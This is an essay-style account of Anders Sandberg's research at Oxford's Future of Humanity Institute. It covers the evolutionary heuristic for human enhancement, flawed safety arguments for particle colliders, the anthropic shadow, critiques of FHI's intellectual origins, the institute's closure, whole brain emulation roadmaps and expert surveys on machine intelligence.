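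One good answer is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and in newborns around 60 percent. That was a heavy burden for hunter-gatherers who were often short of food. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. Food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans, so slightly more brain growth, or more mental energy in exchange for using more calories, might be a good trade-off today even though it was a bad one on the savannah.

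Another answer is that evolution favours whatever helps genes spread, and people want other things. A mediocre mechanic who could never design a BMW could still turn one into a device for collecting rainwater, if the owner wanted that. The last answer is that people have tools and materials that evolution lacked. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, since evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers still can't.

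Some popular enhancements don't pass so easily. Caffeine and the drug modafinil keep people awake. Well-fed people have less need of the energy that sleep saves, but this doesn't show that they can safely sleep less, because sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly.

With the heuristic, Sandberg moved from transhumanist advocacy to a method that a hospital ethics committee could use. In 2001 he had asked whether anyone may stop a person from changing their body. This chapter addresses whether the change is likely to benefit the person, and a transhumanist and a bioconservative could agree on that after looking at the same evidence. It also corrects a weakness in transhumanist writing, which often treated the body as a crude design to be improved.

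The test is easier to pass than it looks, though, because a clever advocate can invent an evolutionary explanation for nearly any trait. It works best where someone can measure the tradeoff, as with the brain's energy use. Even then, as Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge, a drug may have other effects. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) returned to the idea thirteen years later in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, written for a handbook of bioethics.

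### From enhancement to risk

By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg says this was because existential risk and AI looked more urgent and important, and because the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fairly fixed positions. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, but its chapter on AI grew too large and became *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2011 and 2012 FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on the technical side of AI safety.

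The change was more gradual than it may sound. FHI had held a conference on global catastrophic risk in 2008, and both of Sandberg's best-known ideas about risk date from 2010 or earlier. Funding probably affected the timing too. A grant for work on enhancement had covered the early expenses, and a second large grant from Martin's school, for work on future technologies, arrived in 2011.

Sandberg still wrote about human enhancement. With Savulescu and others, he discussed drugs that might strengthen a couple's attachment and "anti-love" drugs for someone who wants to get over a person. In 2014 the group warned that the same technology could become a high-tech "conversion" therapy for sexual minorities. Sandberg had expressed the same fear of coercive medicine in his 2001 paper, and now applied it to a treatment that might plausibly exist.

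### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. The probability that people should care about is then

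P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives P(X|A) but can't give the other terms, because an argument can't fully account for the possibility that it is mistaken. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the second half of the formula is one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in ten thousand, the total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

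A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. One statistical estimate that Ord and colleagues cite suggests that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get. They divide the ways of being wrong into theory, model and calculation:

- Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which heats it from inside. His theory was incomplete.
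- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their model was too narrow.
- NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The main application is to particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider might create a black hole, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had only a one in ten thousand chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the estimated strangelet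 risk.

Physicists sometimes quote much smaller probabilities of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an FHI conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would cause a black-hole disaster. The figure may be a correct output of the model, but people make mistakes far too often for anyone to reasonably be that confident.

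Ord and colleagues work backwards from the number of expected deaths society would accept from the LHC. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in ten thousand of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They think it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument.

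They answer two obvious objections. The first is that if no argument is ever certain, nobody should even drop a pencil. They reply that there is no more reason to think dropping the pencil will end the world than holding on to it will, so the two fears cancel. The second is that their own paper might be wrong. They reply that even if it has only a 10 percent chance of being right, the risk reported as one in a billion rises to about one in ten million.

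The general point survives these objections, but the verdict on the LHC depends on the number they know least about, the chance of disaster given a flaw. Most mistakes in an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand don't make the bridge fall. If the safety argument fails, readers are left with what they believed before, and someone who already thought that colliders almost certainly don't destroy planets can reasonably put the figure far below 0.15 percent. The paper's own example supports a low figure. A real flaw in RHIC's safety case went unnoticed for five years, and when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, the estimated risk was below one in a trillion per year.

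The advice is sounder than the verdict. Ord and colleagues recommend making several independent arguments for safety, so that a flaw in one doesn't undermine the others, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real. They praise the later LHC black-hole study for using several independent arguments. The study argues that such black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they were both stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

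### Anthropic shadow

The LHC has since run for years without destroying the Earth, but this is less clearly reassuring than it sounds, because nobody would have survived to observe a catastrophe. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had warned that the planet's long survival gives "a false sense of security" for this reason. They estimated the risk from the ages of planets instead, and concluded that catastrophes of this kind happen at most once in a billion years.

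Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists estimate these risks largely from traces of past events. But observers can't find the crater of an asteroid that would have prevented their species from evolving, so the worst events are missing from the record they see. The "shadow" is the part of history hidden from observers for this reason, and the effect is strongest for catastrophes that are both very large and recent.

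Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the probability of a huge eruption in a given period, and Q is the probability that humans survive one. They take P as one half and Q as one tenth. Imagine 100 planets like Earth. Fifty have the eruption, and on five of those the inhabitants survive. The other fifty have no eruption. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, and only five of them, about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. In symbols:

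P(eruption | survivors) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

The real probability was 50 percent, 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q falls towards zero, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone.

It is hard to say how much of this is Sandberg's. Ćirković had already published the same model with the same numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), where he thanked Sandberg and Bostrom for discussions and FHI for its hospitality. The joint paper added a version for a series of disasters and a chart of known craters that lacks large recent ones. The journal's editors gave the joint paper their prize for best paper of the year, according to *Papers related to the Anthropic Principle by Nick Bostrom*.

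The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion is probably wrong. Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) argues that the model leaves out the evidence of survival itself. Survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also more likely where catastrophes are rare, so our survival is evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

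In the simple model, suppose people are trying to work out P and find no eruption in their past. The probability of having no eruption and being alive to notice is 1 − P, which doesn't depend on Q. If they do find an eruption, the probability is P times Q, and since Q is the same whatever P is, it doesn't affect which values of P look likely. Either way, they should reason exactly as an astronomer watching the Earth safely from Mars would.

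An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes the point with Russian roulette. You choose at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pull the trigger and live. If survival tells you nothing, you should be happy to switch guns for the next round, which would be a very bad idea. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the same reasoning to nuclear war. It imagines that the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Someone who finds that humanity survived should favour the safer possibility by 90 to 1.

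You can keep the anthropic shadow if you insist that your own existence is never evidence of anything, or if you compare yourself only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. *Against Anthropic Shadow* considers both approaches and finds the second arbitrary. It also notes that Bostrom had said anthropic conclusions should not depend on such choices. Reasoning from one's own existence remains contentious among philosophers, but the critics of the shadow have the stronger case. The original paper's practical advice still holds, which is to count the asteroids now in space as well as the craters left by past impacts.

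*Probing the Improbable* uses a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in RHIC's safety case as an example. They found that the safety case failed to allow for this effect. Thomas extends the criticism to Tegmark and Bostrom's correction. If Thomas is right, the original argument was sounder than Ord and colleagues thought, and their paper repeated a mistake, which would support its general thesis about mistakes in arguments.

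### The dispute over ancestry

Other critics focus more on the origins of FHI's ideas than on its equations. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, and much of the talk about making it safe, descend from transhumanism and, through it, from twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism.

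Part of their evidence concerns ideas. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society, and Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures", the supposed risk that less intelligent people will have more children, among the possible dangers. The rest of their evidence is that the same people appear in one movement after another, and that Bostrom wrote in a 1996 email to the Extropians' list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email in 2023.

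Transhumanism and the study of existential risk were linked, at least at FHI. Sandberg and Bostrom were on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and the WTA's 1998 principles mentioned extinction. Sandberg writes that FHI at first saw AI mostly as a way to amplify human abilities, and that its risks became prominent later. He also says that FHI's members hoped humanity would survive to develop into "wondrous and desirable posthumanities". For them, becoming posthuman was a large part of the potential that an existential catastrophe would destroy.

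The link to eugenics is weaker. James Hughes, the WTA's former secretary, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 to an earlier version of the argument, calling it a conspiracy theory that lumps together movements with incompatible beliefs. Hughes is hardly neutral, but the early WTA included social democrats and libertarians who agreed on little besides enhancement. Bostrom mentioned "dysgenic pressures" in his paper mainly to say that they work too slowly to matter.

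Sandberg's record also counts against the charge of eugenics in its usual sense. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should have children, and he wrote his best-known paper against state control of people's bodies. Gebru and Torres would answer that a newer, "liberal" eugenics works through parents' choices, without coercion. That describes some of FHI's work, such as a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for intelligence, but not the right Sandberg defends, which covers only consenting adults.

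The worry about AI has other origins too. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned about machines that pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop them. Where an idea came from also doesn't settle whether it is true. The origins of FHI's ideas are a good reason to ask whose future it had in mind and who was absent from its discussions, but they don't help find the error in the anthropic shadow argument, which was found by checking the probabilities.

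### The end of FHI

FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, part of the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. Much of it stayed unspent because the faculty limited hiring. In 2020 the faculty froze both hiring and fundraising. FHI's largest team, on AI governance, left the university the next year. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

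Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of work called the Oxford, equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg was on the losing side, and he admits that his history is not unbiased.

He puts some of the blame on FHI itself, writing that it put too little effort into university politics and several times badly misjudged how the rest of Oxford would receive its messages. He adds that it kept the informal habits of a small group for too long after it had grown. Ingdahl made a similar complaint about the informal structures of Swedish transhumanism.

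Sandberg thinks FHI did well to work on subjects before they were fashionable and to stay with them long enough for a field to form. People who have never heard of FHI now talk about existential risk and information hazards, which supports his view. He also thinks modest, long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than a big grant. FHI's history supports this too, since it started with £1.3 million from Martin and later closed despite a grant ten times as large.

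Sandberg now works in Stockholm at the Institute for Futures Studies' Mimir Center, which studies the long-term future. According to unNatural Selection, he researches low-probability, high-impact risks and the ethics of human enhancement there, both of which he also worked on at Oxford. He also sits on the board of ALLFED, a non-profit that plans how to feed people after a global disaster.

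## Whole brain emulation and artificial intelligence

Bostrom's provisional programme for the London conference of July 2000 listed Sandberg's talk "The neuroscience of uploading", an update on cryonics and an optional session of laser gaming. On 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI held an academic workshop on uploading in Oxford, where it invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what it would take to emulate a human brain. Some of the guests had transhumanist connections, including Robin Hanson, who had written for the WTA's journal. The workshop left out ethics, economics and personal identity, on the grounds that those discussions would go better once people understood the brain better.

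Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) expanded the workshop's discussion paper into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that doesn't exist yet should list the untested assumptions and propose experiments to test them. This makes the roadmap fairly easy to check nearly two decades later.

They also separate emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. An emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

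### Scanning, translating and simulating

The roadmap divides the work into three steps. In the first, scanning, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image them with an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, and most of the workshop's participants thought a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres would be enough.

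The second step is to turn the images into a model. Software has to line up the slices, follow each neuron from one slice to the next, find the synapses where neurons connect, and identify the types of cell. It then has to estimate what the images don't directly show, such as the strength of each synapse. In the third step, a computer runs the model, updating every part from moment to moment, along with a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect the body to be a serious obstacle, though they thought a new emulation might need time to learn to use it.

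This plan is attractive because it doesn't require knowing how the brain produces thought. A complete list of the brain's parts, with the local rules by which they affect each other, should be enough. But the plan only works if there is some level of detail below which the details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation". For example, you can emulate an old computer by tracking the bits in its memory and ignoring the electrons. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because the small swirls keep changing the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it too.

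Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, raised a related worry that brains may rely on noise and continuous quantities, so a digital copy would drift away from the original. The drift alone isn't a serious problem, because the original brain would also have behaved differently with slightly different noise. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a brain is probably chaotic and that no copy would match it forever, and they ask only that the emulation behave as the original might have. The harder question is whether the noise hides small-scale processes that the model needs.

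### Why the estimates differ so much

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from general-purpose modules for mental functions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most participants thought that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. These are the roadmap's estimates for a human brain running in real time:

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second | Year when $1 million buys the processing power |
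|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Connections between neurons and when each neuron fires | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each compartment | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier years come from assuming that computing keeps getting cheaper as fast as it had for supercomputers, and the later ones from assuming the slower trend for ordinary computers.

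Each processing figure is the number of parts multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. Level 5 has 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing a thousand operations per update and ten thousand updates per second, for a total of 10²² operations per second. If every molecule matters, an emulation would have to track 10²⁵ molecules a million billion times a second, which takes 10⁴³ operations per second and moves the earliest date to 2111. The estimates therefore depend almost entirely on the level of detail required, which was what the participants knew least about. The dates make the disagreement look smaller than it is, because on these trends computers become ten times as powerful about every four to six years.

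The table's arithmetic is also imprecise. The inputs for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations and a thousand updates, which multiply to 10¹⁹, but the table gives 10¹⁸. An appendix estimates about 10¹⁸ operations per second for the same 10¹⁵ compartments used at level 5, roughly ten thousand times less than the level 5 figure. The appendix seems to count each compartment's thousand or so operations once a second, while the table counts them ten thousand times a second. At the roadmap's own rates, that difference amounts to 15 to 25 years. Sandberg and Bostrom do warn that their estimates are "quite debatable".

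*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concludes that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slower hardware trend, this requires a budget of a billion dollars, which would buy a sufficient computer in about 2049. With a million dollars, the date is 2068. These dates cover only when the computer would be ready. The roadmap has no comparable forecast for scanning a whole human brain or for working out what its synapses do.

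### What has come true since 2007

In his 2024 history of FHI, Sandberg described a second Oxford workshop, held in 2023, where many of the original participants reviewed progress. He wrote that "many of the blue-sky visions of 2007 are now practical reality".

He is right about scanning. In 2008 the only complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete, checked diagrams of an adult female fruit fly's brain and of a male's whole central nervous system. Several groups have imaged the entire brain of a larval zebrafish. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

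Work on mammal brains is much further behind. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It covers 0.2 percent of the brain, and people have fully checked only about 2 percent of the reconstructed neurons. Correcting the local branches of one difficult neuron takes about 40 hours. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading.

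AI may quickly lower the cost of proofreading. A system called PATHFINDER increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If it did as well on a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading would drop to between $80 million and $250 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate immediately, and their roadmap made the worm an early milestone, well before mice. Researchers now have about ten wiring diagrams of the worm's nervous system, and their models of it reproduce some basic behaviours. Models of the whole fly brain correctly predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But most of these models leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave, and nobody has yet shown that a model of either animal works by the same mechanisms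 as the real animal.

Researchers still lack the data on brain function that emulation requires. They can image a preserved brain over years, but they have to record neural activity while the brain is working, and no one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The best figures are about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, mostly at speeds too slow to catch single impulses. The roadmap proposed inferring what a synapse does from how it looks, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge. They also say that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, so the question that produced the enormous range in the 2008 estimates is still open.

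Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to be manageable and processing power to hold back whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues find the reverse for mammals. They estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one current top-end chip can perform, but also one or two terabytes of memory. The chip has 0.288 terabytes.

Sandberg doesn't seem to dispute any of this. On the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, he calls the report "the most useful quantitative update I've seen" on the roadmap. His 2024 sentence is fair if the visions are about microscopes and wiring diagrams, but a reader could easily take it to mean someone has emulated an animal.

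He had earlier replaced the roadmap's dates with probabilities. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran a model many times with random values for the speed of progress in computing, scanning and neuroscience. It gave a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute, where one of the 2025 report's co-authors works, also describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

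### Treating emulations well

Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he once turned off his office computer and realised he was deleting a neural network. He wondered whether he had killed something. He decided that the network was simpler than the bacteria he was squashing by walking across the floor, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

*Ethics of brain emulations*, a paper Sandberg published in 2014, discusses how to treat emulations that might suffer. He expected scientists to emulate animals before people, and perhaps to use the emulations in place of laboratory animals. He did not expect anyone to be able to prove whether software can suffer, so he proposed a principle of analogy, under which people should assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original unless there is evidence that it doesn't. By this principle, if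 pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Researchers could give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

The principle seems right for a complete emulation, since the precautions take little effort and the possible wrong is large. It is much harder to apply to a less complete model. A current model of a fly uses a real fly's wiring but omits most of its chemistry, and the principle sets no limit on how much a model can leave out before it stops deserving the treatment of a fly. Leaving out the pain system also makes the emulation less useful, particularly for studying pain.

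Creating a human emulation would probably destroy the original brain, which Live Science compares to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The first scans might be poor and produce brain-damaged people, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. Sandberg also asks who is bound by a contract after one party has been copied, and how to stop someone winning an election by making copies of themselves. Death would become a matter of degree, because an emulation that dies and is restarted from last week's backup loses a week, which is bad but doesn't seem as bad as permanent death.

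Sandberg thinks reasoning alone won't show whether software can suffer, and that researchers will have to build a human emulation and ask it. It is hard to see how this would help. A faithful copy of someone who believes they are conscious will say that it is conscious whether or not it feels anything, because it reproduces whatever made the original say so.

### Is it dangerous?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who worked on digital rights, conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. The first emulations will be slow and few if computing power is the last requirement to be met, but if neuroscience comes last, there may already be enough computers to run huge numbers of them. Sandberg's Monte Carlo model allows for cases where computing power far exceeds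 what emulation needs by the time it becomes possible.

The safety of emulation also depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can effectively protect their computing time, but that it could destabilise international politics if computing time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour open science and free software because they see some reason to think computers can be made secure, but they accept that openness could be more dangerous if computers can't be.

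The argument for developing emulation while computers are still slow gets weaker each year that chips improve and emulation doesn't arrive. It also leaves out a risk. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that nobody can produce a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which AI researchers could use to build dangerous systems. That is plausible in principle, but AI companies have got very far without scanned brains, so a partial emulation would have to offer them something their present methods lack.

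### The faster route to machine intelligence

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because researchers could measure how far they still had to go. They also listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. In 2011, they asked other people for their views on the subject.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled the participants at an FHI conference on 16 January 2011 and got 35 replies, a response rate of about 41 percent. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for humans "in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and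 2150. Sandberg announced the results on his blog in *When will we get our robot overlords?* (2011).

Of the 32 people who answered a question about what form the first human-level AI would take, only 8 expected it to be very close to a human brain, while 12 expected it to be substantially inspired by biology and 12 expected it to be completely artificial. Several said that the emulation of a monkey or another mammal would be a sign that human-level AI was at most five years away, and one named AI mathematicians as good as the best humans. AI has come a good deal closer to producing such mathematicians than neuroscience has to emulating a mammal. Many participants gave a lot of weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the split reflected individual uncertainty more than disagreement between optimists and pessimists.

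Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt". The sample was small, participants had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and some came in groups that probably shared opinions. A month before IBM's Watson beat the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the median participant gave it a 64.5 percent chance. In 2024, Sandberg credited FHI with pioneering systematic surveys of experts on AI. That is a little generous, because the 2011 report compares its own results with a survey from a 2009 AI conference and a 2007 poll. He was more sceptical of such surveys' value, writing that experts show little consensus and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts. He also noted that forecasts based on computing power can fail if algorithms improve enough, which is also a fair criticism of his own roadmap.

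By the 2023 workshop, the question was whether emulation could still matter. Sandberg's talk there was titled "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, Or too Little, Too Late?", according to the Foresight Institute, the technology nonprofit that ran the workshop with FHI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines the hope that emulations could supply large amounts of trusted human thinking while people are trying to make advanced AI safe. Another hope is that AI modelled on the brain might be easier to align with human values.

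The race between whole brain emulation and AI is nearly over. Emulation is decades away and researchers have not yet emulated a worm, so it can't help to supervise the AI systems that exist now. Its best chance is for AI to do much of the work, as AI has begun to do with proofreading. But that AI would have to be good enough to solve neuroscience before there were any emulations to help control it, and the hope was that emulations would come first. Emulation could still matter a great deal afterwards, as a way for people to live.

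Sandberg had earlier worked on controlling AI directly, for instance in a 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom on "oracle AI", a system that its makers keep isolated and use to answer questions. More recently he has turned to the institutions around AI. In *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, he discusses a scenario in which AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2030, but energy, data centres and waste heat still limit what it can do. The episode also covers how such AI could upend markets and governments, why states react more slowly than companies, and how one set of values might become locked in.

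He also discusses failures of coordination between many AI systems, and the difference between predictability and reliability. A chess program that beats everyone is reliable, although nobody can predict its moves, and a broken clock is predictable without being reliable. People who want to hand important work to AI need reliability more than predictability, but reliability is harder to test for, particularly when the system and its surroundings keep changing.

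Sandberg's recent talks for the Foresight Institute include "AI & Leviathan", from 2025, and "Law, Liberty and Leviathan: AI and the Future of Human Autonomy". Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a state powerful enough to keep everyone safe. The subject is awkward for Sandberg because in 2001 he treated central power as the main threat to people's control over their own bodies and brains, but he has since spent two decades studying dangers that might be easiest to prevent with a strong central power.
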